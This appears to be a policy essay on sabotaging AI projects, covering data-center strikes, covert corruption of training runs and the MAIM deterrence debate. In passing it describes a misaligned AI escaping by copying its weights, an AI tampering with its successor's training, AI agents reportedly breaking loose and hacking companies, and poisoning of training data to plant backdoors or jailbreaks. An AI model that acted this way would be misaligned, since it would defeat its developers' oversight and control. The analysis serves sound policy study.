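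Companies still prefer to build enormous campuses. Epoch AI expects them to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place, because several sites mean more permits, more engineering and more things that can break. Future training methods might also need faster communication than long-distance links can provide. Dispersal therefore has real drawbacks, but they look small enough for a company with its own fiber to accept if it seriously expected to be bombed. The company would have to disperse before the first strike, because afterward it would have to lay cable during a war.

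### Open models and hidden projects

A project that somehow lost every copy of its weights could download one of the open-weight models that several developers release. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model best at hacking, was as good at it as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. The gap may be larger in other fields. Even so, losing its weights would set a leading developer back by perhaps half a year, provided it still had chips.

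No weapons program had a fallback like this. Open models also limit what an attack can prevent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A state could not keep that ability from rivals by destroying a data center.

Staying at the frontier in secret is much harder. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about a fifteenth of the compute at Colossus 2. If its methods were as good as anyone's and became ten times more efficient each year, then in about 14 months it could match what Colossus 2 can do today, without adding chips. But the largest open sites would keep growing. If they increased their compute 2.5-fold a year, the hidden project would fall another five months behind every year.

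It would probably do worse than that, because it couldn't easily hire leading researchers or test its ideas at full scale. Getting the chips might not be the main obstacle, since smugglers have already brought many of them into China.

A hidden project is more dangerous if it only has to reach a fixed level of capability. The Marin run needs about 2 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's power figures for the same racks, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. It will use only about half a percent of the compute that went into Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a site that size could train a model to Grok 4's level a little over two years after Grok 4.

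### If the target is a misaligned AI system

In every precedent, the attacker was trying to stop people from building something. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to be able to disable a project whose developers might lose control of their AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, agree that such a loss of control is plausible and note that nuclear weapons, unlike advanced AI, can't escape by themselves. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might escape by copying its own weights to other computers.

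A strike could destroy a trained AI system only if every copy was still at the sites it hit. Copying 2 terabytes of weights takes under half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection, and about three days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Israel faced a similar deadline when it bombed Syria's reactor, but analysts could watch the cooling pipes being installed. A copy leaving a data center is much harder to see.

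A late strike would still weaken the system. It might go from running many thousands of copies at once to running a few on rented or stolen machines, and it could not train a more capable successor without far more chips. Unlike a human research team, it would lose its workforce and its equipment together. Compute would still limit it, so checks by cloud companies on who was renting their chips could do more to contain it than further bombing.

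Investigators would then have to find the remaining copies. If there were 20 and they had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, they would have about a 36 percent chance of finding them all. Inspectors in Iraq also had to search for unknown sites, but no one could copy those sites during the search.

Most of the methods governments have used to end weapons programs would not work against a misaligned AI. Iraq accepted inspectors, and Iran agreed to dilute its uranium, partly to get sanctions lifted. A misaligned AI has no economy to sanction and no government to overthrow. It might bargain if it wanted to keep running, but nobody could check that it had deleted its hidden copies.

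The government of the country hosting the system could still bargain, and it would have its own reasons to want the system stopped. It could cut the power without destroying the records that might show where copies had gone. Another state would have reason to attack only if that government refused to act or did not believe the warning. In that case the government would probably see the attack as an attempt to cripple its AI industry, and its developers would respond by storing more copies of their models' weights, including the misaligned system's, in more places.

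## Covert sabotage of AI training

A saboteur who followed the example of Stuxnet would leave an AI project's chips running and secretly make the training slower or the finished model worse. The developer would lose time without knowing anyone had attacked it. But recovery would usually be easier than it was at Natanz, because the developer could return to a copy of the model from before the damage began, while Iran had to build new centrifuges.

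### What sabotage could do

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A subverted coding model might write insecure software only when a particular government was using it. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is fairly easy to notice because developers can measure a model's abilities, while a subverted model can behave normally in tests.

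An attacker could also slow the training down, which Banerjee and Aarne consider quite plausible in an intense arms race between the United States and China. The slowdown would have to be small to stay hidden, because engineers watch training speed closely. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recorded 442 drops in efficiency over three months. An unnoticed 10 percent reduction in speed would extend a 90-day run to 100 days.

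Falsifying experimental results might do more lasting harm. The closest precedent is Fast16, malware from 2005 that researchers deciphered only in 2026. It interfered with computer simulations of nuclear explosions, almost certainly in Iran, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Engineers would probably have concluded that their designs were failing, even if the designs were sound. David Albright thinks the effect was to "waste time, resources, and lower the overall morale."

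How much time Iran lost is unknown. Symantec's *Fast16* notes that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after adding it for a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had blamed the software and gone back to the older version. Albright thinks that Iran's weapons work continued only on a much smaller scale after 2003. If so, Fast16 may have delayed a program that was making little progress.

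If someone falsified the results of an AI developer's experiments, its researchers might abandon a good training method because it seemed not to work. Restoring an old copy of the model would not correct that mistake, which would last until somebody tried the method again or a competitor succeeded with it.

### The ByteDance intern and later cases

The best-known real case of sabotaged AI training involved an insider, not a state. ByteDance says a doctoral intern tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It dismissed him in August. Fortune (2024) reported that posts on Chinese social media in October claimed he had caused up to $10 million in damage and had sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless."

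ByteDance denied rumors that it had lost millions of dollars and the use of thousands of chips, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. It said the tampering had disrupted a research project in its commercialization technology team but had not affected its official projects. In November it sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for such a large sum.

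Nearly all the public details come from ByteDance, which could reassure customers by understating the harm or help its lawsuit by overstating it. Even by the company's account, one junior person disrupted training in two successive months.

Outsiders can tamper with training too. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The planted text let users get around the model's safety restrictions. The researcher worked alone and did not need access to DeepSeek's systems.

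A prominent criminal case from 2026 involved alleged spying, not sabotage. OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room on September 30, and the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers nine days later (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors say he had communicated with a Saudi royal (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November 2026. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or code.

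The case is still relevant to sabotage because a saboteur needs detailed knowledge of the target. Stuxnet's makers had to know how the centrifuges at Natanz were arranged, and someone listening to an AI company's executives could learn which training run mattered most and when it would start. Banerjee and Aarne think states have had little reason so far to sabotage rival models, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

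### Why the loss is limited

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. If a 90-day run becomes corrupted on day 20 and the developer notices on day 50, it can return to the copy from day 20 and repeat the lost 30 days, finishing on day 120. The figures in the table are based on a developer that saves a copy every day, knows when the damage began and restarts immediately.

| Damage begins | Developer notices | Days lost | Run finishes |
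|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 21 | 1 | Day 91 |
| Day 20 | Day 50 | 30 | Day 120 |
| Day 20 | Day 90 | 70 | Day 160 |
| Start of run | Day 90 | 90 | Day 180 |

The developer loses the time between corruption and detection. If it catches the problem before releasing the model, this loss can't exceed the length of the run. The loss would be somewhat larger if the developer could not date the damage. For example, if a run were corrupted on day 20 and the problem were detected on day 50, the developer would lose 30 days. If engineers knew only that the corruption happened after day 10, they would have to go back to day 10 and lose 40 days.

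Wan and colleagues found that ByteDance could save a copy of a model after every training step, many times an hour, and slow the run by less than 0.9 percent. But the developer also has to keep old copies, since the recent ones may all contain the damage. For a model with a trillion weights, each copy needs 2 terabytes for the weights and about 12 more for the data required to resume training. Ninety daily copies would therefore need about 1,300 terabytes of storage, a small expense for a company that can afford the chips.

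The wasted computing is much more expensive. Thirty wasted days would cost about $1.2 billion at the highest rate Anthropic agreed to pay for capacity at the Colossus data centers. But the chips would still work afterward, unlike the centrifuges Iran had to replace after Stuxnet.

Hidden corruption can set back a training run further than a bombing would, because the developer may keep training without noticing it. But after a bombing, the developer would also have to find new chips.

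Models sometimes recover from damage during training without intervention. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong results without any error message. It found that some models recovered when errors struck midway through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. When errors struck near the end, one model scored zero on the test it was being trained for. Late damage is therefore the most harmful to the finished model but the easiest to undo, because the last good copy is recent.

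An attacker could try to corrupt every run. If this added 30 days to each 90-day run, the developer would finish three models in the time planned for four. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether repeated sabotage is viable. Sabotage would probably get harder after the first discovery, as it did with Stuxnet. The paper also notes that large training runs may be fairly easy to sabotage, but a small amount of further training on an existing model could finish before another state knew about it.

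### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

AI training goes wrong so often that sabotage could easily be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Over three months at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted about 38,000 failures with a clear error message and about 6,000 without one. Silent data corruption is rarer but still routine. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), Google encountered it every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta reported six cases in 54 days.

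The symptoms of a faulty training run often do not reveal the cause. A run can start producing meaningless numbers because of bad data, a programming mistake or a faulty chip. ByteDance engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible for such a fault. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into small models, and some caused brief jumps in the training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its data), but healthy runs have similar jumps.

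Automatic detectors help but miss many errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector on two small models. The detector caught 71 percent of the deliberately introduced errors in one model and 63 percent in the other, but fewer than half of the smallest errors. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

If each error had an independent 37 percent chance of escaping, the chance that five would all escape would be less than 1 percent. But a saboteur would not choose errors at random, and one who found a kind of error that the detector missed could keep using it, much as a hidden weapons plant escapes every inspection of the known sites.

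Developers can often recover without learning the cause. ByteDance's system removes groups of suspect machines without identifying the faulty one, and it can return to an earlier version of the code. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest training step undid much of the harm from the errors they introduced. These measures would also work against some sabotage, but a person who tampered with the code can do it again, unlike a broken chip that engineers have removed from the run.

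Looking for a culprit behind every failure would take a great deal of engineers' time. One communication fault at ByteDance took an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. At that rate, investigating all 44,000 failures would take one engineer about 33 years of work. After Stuxnet came to light, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage whenever equipment misbehaved. An AI company that caught one saboteur might likewise lose more time to suspicion and new restrictions on its staff than it had lost to the sabotage.

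### More open than Natanz, but quicker to repair

Unlike Natanz, AI companies have large staffs who work over networks and use software written by outsiders. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI developers "remarkably lax." AI companies' engineers also change code and data constantly. ByteDance's engineers stopped and restarted training more than 9,500 times in three months to make such changes, and a harmful one could be hard to spot among so many.

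Much of the training data comes from the public internet, where anyone can post material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models with up to 13 billion weights. But an outsider can't be sure that a developer will collect the documents or that they will get through its filters.

Open models can now build working browser attacks, so breaking into an AI company no longer requires an intelligence agency's budget, but causing damage that stays hidden still takes a different skill.

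But AI training is much easier to check than a hall of centrifuges. Developers test their models repeatedly and record the loss for each saved copy. Banerjee and Aarne say that direct tampering with the weights would stand out against this record. Constant changes to the code also make sabotage harder, because an attack designed for one version may fail on the next. Fast16's makers had to adapt it to as many as ten versions of the simulation software.

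Defenders can use AI too. The researcher who found Fast16 in 2019 could not work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyze it. OpenAI says its models helped trace the recording device to the engineer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage of AI projects increasingly infeasible.

An AI project in 2026 is probably easier to infiltrate than Natanz was, but harder to delay for long. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that cyberattacks alone could completely stop AI development. One successful operation might delay a project by a month or two, whereas losing half its chips might set a leading company back three to six months.

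### If the developer releases a damaged model

The limit on lost time holds only if the developer catches the damage before people rely on the model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence subverting an American coding model in 2028 so that it writes slightly more flawed software than it should, but only for American users. By the time the developer finds out nine months later, banks, government agencies and defense contractors have installed code that nobody can trust. The developer could restore an old copy of the model in minutes, but replacing the code would take far longer.

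An attacker who only wanted to slow a rival down could cause similar harm by accident. Developers would probably notice general damage as lower test scores, but they might miss damage to behavior they rarely test, such as how a model acts in an emergency or whether it refuses a dangerous request. Albright doubts that Fast16's false results would have reached a real weapon, because the engineers would have noticed that something was wrong and kept working on the design. But a damaged training run produces the model itself, which a company may release within weeks.

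Competition makes this more likely. A developer that found on day 85 that something had gone wrong on day 20 would have to repeat 65 days of training. If a rival was about to release a better model, the developer's managers might prefer to patch the damaged one and hope that the fix worked. Sabotage would then have gained the attacker very little time and left the public with a less reliable system.

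The damage could also spread to later models, since AI systems write much of the code used to train their successors. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI systems among the possible saboteurs, because one might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Developers would have to consider that the systems they use to check the code for sabotage could be the saboteurs.

Some states might want to sabotage a rival's project because they fear that the rival will lose control of its AI. Quietly degrading the training is a poor way to prevent that. If the sabotage weakened the model's safety training but left its abilities mostly intact, the rival could end up deploying a system that was harder to control.

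## Threatening sabotage to restrain AI projects

MAIM is a form of deterrence, which means discouraging an action by threatening to punish it or make it fail. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to expect that its rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence, so that no state makes one. If this worked, nobody would have to attack a data center. Most of the attacks on weapons programs had a different purpose. Israel planned its raids on Iraq and Syria in secret because it wanted to destroy the reactors rather than deter anyone from building them.

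### What MAIM involves

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how rival powers may soon behave, not calling for attacks. Their account relies on the "relative ease" of spying on a rival's AI project and sabotaging it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the biggest data centers are hard to bury because they give off so much heat, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

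The threatened actions form an escalation ladder, and each step gives the rival a chance to back down. A state would begin with covert sabotage of training and move on to open cyberattacks if the rival continued. Physical strikes on data centers would be a late resort, followed by attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

The proposal also includes measures to make this standoff less dangerous. Rivals would discuss in advance what they could not tolerate. They would build data centers in remote places, so that a strike would kill few people, and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that nobody could sabotage them, in effect leaving their own AI industries open to attack as long as their rivals did the same.

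### Airstrikes to enforce a treaty

In a 2023 op-ed in Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He argued that if a country outside the agreement broke the limits, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Under MAIM, each state judges for itself when a rival's project has become too dangerous. Members of a treaty would instead agree on a limit beforehand and could set it far below superintelligence. If they banned data centers above a certain size, an attacker would not have to guess what the chips inside were computing. There is no close nuclear precedent for a treaty enforced by attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorize its members to bomb violators, and the UN Security Council condemned Israel for destroying Iraq's Osirak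 reactor.

If the United States and China both joined such a treaty, most of the countries its members might have to enforce it against would have no nuclear weapons, as was true of Iraq and Syria. If either stayed out, the members would be threatening a nuclear power, as states would under MAIM.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence and suggests that MAIM move toward earlier limits. The target must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The threatening state must be able and willing to attack. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target must take both into account. Abecassis finds MAIM weakest on the red line, and suggests drawing it at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Both are easier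 to see than a model's abilities, but such a limit would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Why successful threats are hard to count

Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and a rival threatens to attack any that tries. Six give up. The rival bombs the other four's programs and seriously delays one. Historians would find four attacks and one success, although the threat might also have stopped up to six programs. They could not credit it with all six, because some of those governments might have given up anyway.

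Real cases don't clearly show whether threats of attack stop weapons programs. Iran apparently stopped its warhead work in 2003, the year the United States overthrew the government of neighboring Iraq, and fear of being next may have been one reason. North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor in 1994 after the United States considered bombing it, but North Korea also got a deal in return.

We therefore can't infer how often threats work from a count of past attacks. The count does help us judge what a government would risk by ignoring a threat, and whether an attacker would know when to act.

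### Seeing progress inside a known data center

The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI systems that do AI research, so counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centers also misses better algorithms, model designs and data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used much less infrastructure for its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American developers used for their frontier models, and senior US officials said they were surprised.

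Companies can also use a model internally before outsiders know what it can do. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements implied. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, but this case was probably easier to detect than most, because OpenAI is one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world and some of the agents' activity was on the open internet.

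A speed-up in research is even harder to see, because it doesn't require a new building. Hendrycks and Khoja are most worried about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that begins. A rival that took three months to notice would lose half the time for warnings, negotiation and sabotage if the process took six months, but only an eighth if it took two years.

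Arnold also worries about false alarms. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and think it is close to superintelligence when it is only expanding its cloud services. Such mistakes could easily outnumber correct warnings. If 5 of 100 projects are dangerous, and analysts flag 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones, they will flag 4 dangerous projects and 9 or 10 harmless ones. About 70 percent of their warnings will then be wrong.

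Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to war, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that states would fear each other's secret progress anyway, and that MAIM at least encourages inspections. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened to attack may feel it has to act on an uncertain warning to stay credible, when it would otherwise be freer to wait for better evidence.

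It is also unclear how the inspections would begin. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept them, but Abecassis points out that a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying. But a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it, so the target may take monitoring for preparation to steal. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that theft could help, because a copy of the rival's model narrows the gap that makes the project threatening. A copy would help less if the thief had far fewer chips to run it on.

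### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line against using a huge fleet of AI systems to develop the next generation autonomously. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could enforce such a line, because a rival can approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. If AI made a company's research 10 percent faster each month, the research would be about three times as fast after a year, though no month would look much different from the one before.

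Crossing the line is also hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. As Abecassis notes, a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, even if its developer only wanted to sell a coding tool. Developers often can't predict a new model's abilities, and they keep improving models after the main training run.

Uranium enrichment is much easier to measure than AI progress, and advancing in small steps still worked for Iran, which stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 percent for four years before anyone openly bombed its plants. A government watching an AI project would usually have nothing comparable to the nuclear inspectors' figures.

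Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They think states could clarify their limits through talks, and that a first, mild act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

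The point about ambiguity is sound, but the power grid is an example that favors it. If an attack blacked out a large part of the country, everyone would know immediately that something serious had happened. A company that automated the last tenth of its research might not be sure when it had crossed the line. Mild sabotage is also a poor warning if the developer mistakes it for one of the thousands of ordinary faults that occur in training.

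### Whether the threat of delay is enough

A state deciding whether to race has to compare giving up its AI project with possibly losing it to sabotage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that the two are about equally bad for the state. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason not to race.

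Abecassis makes a related point by distinguishing denial from punishment. Denial means convincing a rival that its project will fail, while punishment means threatening to hurt the rival in other ways even if the project succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is denial, which strategists often consider the less dangerous of the two, but it has to be nearly certain to work. Losing half its chips would probably delay a developer by only a few months. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but no team managed to stop the other.

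The more a state expects to gain from winning the AI race, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it. Suppose that holding back is worth nothing to a state, winning is worth 100, and losing its project to sabotage is worth minus 20. The state will race unless sabotage has at least an 83 percent chance of stopping it. If winning is worth 1,000, the required chance is 98 percent. If leaders think that superintelligence offers almost unlimited gains, only near-certain failure will stop them from trying. Some critics conclude that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always do better by changing course alone.

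*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with nuclear deterrence. In its model, a nuclear first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, *D* is the damage if this fails, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, a strike with an even chance of working needs a prize of at least 120. If the chance is only 10 percent, the prize must be worth 1,000. A state whose weapons can survive an attack therefore gives its rival a strong reason to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates completely and nobody can retaliate, so waiting does not make a state any safer.

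Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because rivals would disrupt the project before it was finished. This addresses the objection about retaliation but makes MAIM depend entirely on disruption working. They add that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race, since the state would have to spend money protecting its project instead of improving its AI. Refusing to stop after repeated warnings would also reveal the state's intentions. These benefits are real, but they fall well short of preventing superintelligence.

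The calculation also assumed that holding back was worth nothing. If holding back meant that the rival would too, and the state valued that at 40, sabotage would need only a 50 percent chance of working to deter it. But if the state expected its rival to race ahead and leave it 50 points worse off, it would race even if sabotage was certain to work. A promise of mutual restraint can therefore matter as much as the threat. *Against racing to AGI* favors deterrence partly because it should slow both sides.

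*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this problem from the American side. Other governments may fear "trampling," in which the United States uses an overwhelming lead in AI to undermine their countries' survival, and they may attack first to prevent it. Reassuring them is difficult because, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a state with such a lead could break any earlier promise. One idea is to train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor system without the same rule, but China would still have to believe that the rule was real.

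### Mazarr's case for resilience

Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable. Neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither had to hurry. Under MAIM, each side would be constantly ready to strike first without knowing when the danger had become real. In an earlier critique, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

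Hendrycks and Khoja had already responded to that critique by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the act of aggression and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. That may be a fair moral point, but it doesn't address the practical risk that two governments that both believe they are defending themselves can still start a war by misjudging each other.

Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, rather than at one decisive moment. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their own societies harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter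 rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

Mazarr predicted early in 2026 that dangerous incidents might begin within months, including some in which AI systems caused harm on their own. The OpenAI agents' attacks that summer fit this prediction, but they do not show that progress will stay gradual. His strategy is weakest if progress is abrupt. If one developer suddenly moved far ahead or lost control of its AI, the measures that protected its data centers from foreign attack would also make the system harder for anyone else to stop.

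### Pressure to hide

Mazarr wants states to disperse, conceal and harden parts of their AI industries. Under MAIM, the same steps would look like preparations to race. Past attacks on weapons programs suggest that a threatened state will take them anyway. Iraq scattered its nuclear program after the Osirak raid, and Iran built deeper underground after the explosions at Natanz.

Deterrence by sabotage also requires AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing dangerous models but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. That level is hard to maintain, because a company would struggle to leave a weakness that only Chinese intelligence can exploit, and the required level will change as AI makes hacking easier. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies became secure enough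 to stop covert sabotage, only missile threats would be left.

### What the Iran war added to the debate

In September 2025, three months after the American bombing of Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with US efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The comparison doesn't help their case much. The threat of attack may have discouraged Iran from building a bomb, but it did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60 percent. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

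Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in March 2026. Kutuzov, writing for the business outlet Oninvest, contrasted the attacks with the MAIM paper's expectation that physical strikes were unlikely. The attacks do not refute what the paper expected of AI rivals, because Iran was fighting a war, not trying to prevent superintelligence. But they weaken one of Wildeford and Delaney's arguments, that governments regard missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable.

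After the first strikes, Iran's Revolutionary Guard also made an explicit threat by publishing a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE (*Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom*, 2026). In May, Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) argued that the strikes were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and had failed. The claim that they failed now looks premature, since by September the UAE was reportedly replacing its single huge campus with smaller, hardened sites. Iran seems to have changed how the UAE will build its data centers, but not whether it will build them. MAIM's supporters instead want a rival to limit its ambitions and leave its data centers exposed.

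### When the target has nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of nuclear war could deter sabotage of AI projects. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who feared American superintelligence would have to decide whether they feared nuclear retaliation more.

Suppose another country's leaders thought an attack on American data centers carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, which they considered twice as bad as American domination. If the attack would halve the chance of domination, it would make sense only if they thought domination was more than 40 percent likely. If it would reduce that chance by only a tenth, it would not make sense even if they thought domination was certain. Attacks that merely delay a project are therefore much harder to justify against the United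 States than they were against Iraq.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something that looks as harmless as AI research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. By then an attack might come too late, because the rival could already have copied its best models elsewhere.

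Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that all of this happens. The first two alone give a 42 percent chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States backs down.

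Delaney's 60 percent for the delay looks too high. To set the whole American industry back six months, China would probably have to disable well over half its computing power. That would mean hitting many sites, and Mazarr doubts that either country could reach enough of them in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But Delaney's estimate leaves out the case in which the threat alone persuades the United States to slow down, the outcome MAIM's supporters most want.

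It is still unclear how the United States would respond to sabotage of its AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap in American strategy and recommends committing in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It proposes a detailed, mostly classified policy and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. If China expected nothing worse than sanctions, it would have less reason to refrain from cyberattacks on American AI projects than if it expected nuclear retaliation.
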